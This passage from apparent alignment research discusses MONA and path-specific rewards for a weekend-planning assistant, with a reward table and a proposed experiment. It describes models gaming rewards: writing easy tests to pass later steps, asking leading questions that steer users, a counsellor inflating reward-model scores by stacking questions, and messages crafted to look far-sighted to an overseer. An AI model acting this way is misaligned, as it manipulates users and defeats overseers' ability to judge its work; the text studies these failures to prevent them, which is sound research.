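The paper's experiments include short tasks for language models and a grid world in which an agent can tamper with a sensor. In one of the language tasks, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to write tests that are easy to pass, because they make the next step more rewarding. With *MONA*, the reward for writing the tests includes only that step's own reward and the overseer's approval, so the model gains nothing by making the next step easier. Writing easy tests resembles asking a leading question, which makes the user easier to satisfy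 before the assistant presents its plan.

For the weekend assistant, the overseer would judge the first message before the user replies. Suppose the overseer expects a neutral question to lead to a plan worth 0.80. After the 0.05 penalty for asking, the question gets a reward of 0.75, while a city plan sent immediately gets 0.60. If the assistant asks the leading question, hikers it persuades to prefer the city may love their city plans, but that reward goes only to the second message. The overseer's judgment alone determines the reward for the leading question.

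| How the first message earns its reward | City plan at once | Neutral question | Leading question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By itself, without the later plan | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| By the result, judged by what the user wants at the end | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| By the result, with a simulated user who can't change their mind | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| By an overseer who takes off 0.10 for leading wording | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

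The partial cut also gives both questions 0.75, as in the third row, so the assistant can end up choosing the leading question just because it takes slightly less effort. An overseer can prevent this by disapproving of the wording. The overseer also doesn't need to know what this user would have said or wanted after a different message, which experiments generally can't recover.

In exchange, the method demands a lot of judgment from the overseer:

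- *Seeing what a question is worth.* The neutral question wins only if the overseer expects the later plan to be worth more than 0.65, so the overseer has to recognise at least a quarter of the real improvement of 0.20. If a good question looks pointless to the overseer, the assistant won't learn to ask it. Training on results can discover such questions.
- *Judging the right thing.* If the overseer predicts how pleased the user will be at the end, the leading question earns 0.95 again, this time because the overseer foresaw the conversion and approved.
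- *Recognising influence.* The overseer has to notice subtle steering, such as a menu that leaves out an option. If it doesn't, the message can still change the user. But the change brings no extra reward, so training doesn't push the assistant to get better at it.
- *Resisting flattery of its own tastes.* The assistant can still learn to write messages that merely look far-sighted.

*MONA* openly accepts the last of these tradeoffs. It gives up some protection against single-step tricks to prevent multi-step ones, on the view that single-step tricks are easier to deal with. Baldo and colleagues' counsellor shows that single-step tricks aren't always easy to deal with. Its reward model was a kind of overseer, since it learned from experts' opinions of single replies, and the counsellor got high scores from it by stacking questions.

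An overseer could use a calculation like REVOIR's, which estimates a question's value by simulating answers from users with different fixed intentions. Because those intentions can't change during the simulation, the estimate would count what the assistant might learn but not what it might gain by persuasion. The overseer would then have to judge only whether the question is fair, though errors in the simulated answers would cause errors in the approval.

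### Asking and steering in the same test

None of these studies trained a dialogue model with a path-specific objective and measured both how well it asks questions and how much it steers the user. The clarification studies used goals that the assistant couldn't change, so they couldn't detect steering. Williams and colleagues and Yue and colleagues looked for manipulation but not for useful questions. Sahbane and colleagues trained agents with a path-specific objective, but only in small signalling games. Wan and colleagues' teaching experiment comes closest, because it rewarded learning about the user and also revealed steering, but its rewards didn't exclude effects through any causal path.

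A direct test could train copies of one model with different rewards: the user's final satisfaction, a full cut, a partial cut and an overseer's approval. All the copies would talk to the same users, including some whose preferences can change and a small group who are especially easy to persuade. The researchers would count how often each copy asks a question when the answer would change its plan, and how often it asks when the answer wouldn't. They would also compare what users want afterwards with what similar users want after the default message. They should report the results for easily persuaded users separately, since the average could hide them.

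Steering and clarification have to be measured on the same model. A model that never asks questions could score well on steering just by sending everyone a city plan, and one that asks constantly could score well on clarification while persuading people who want to hike not to.
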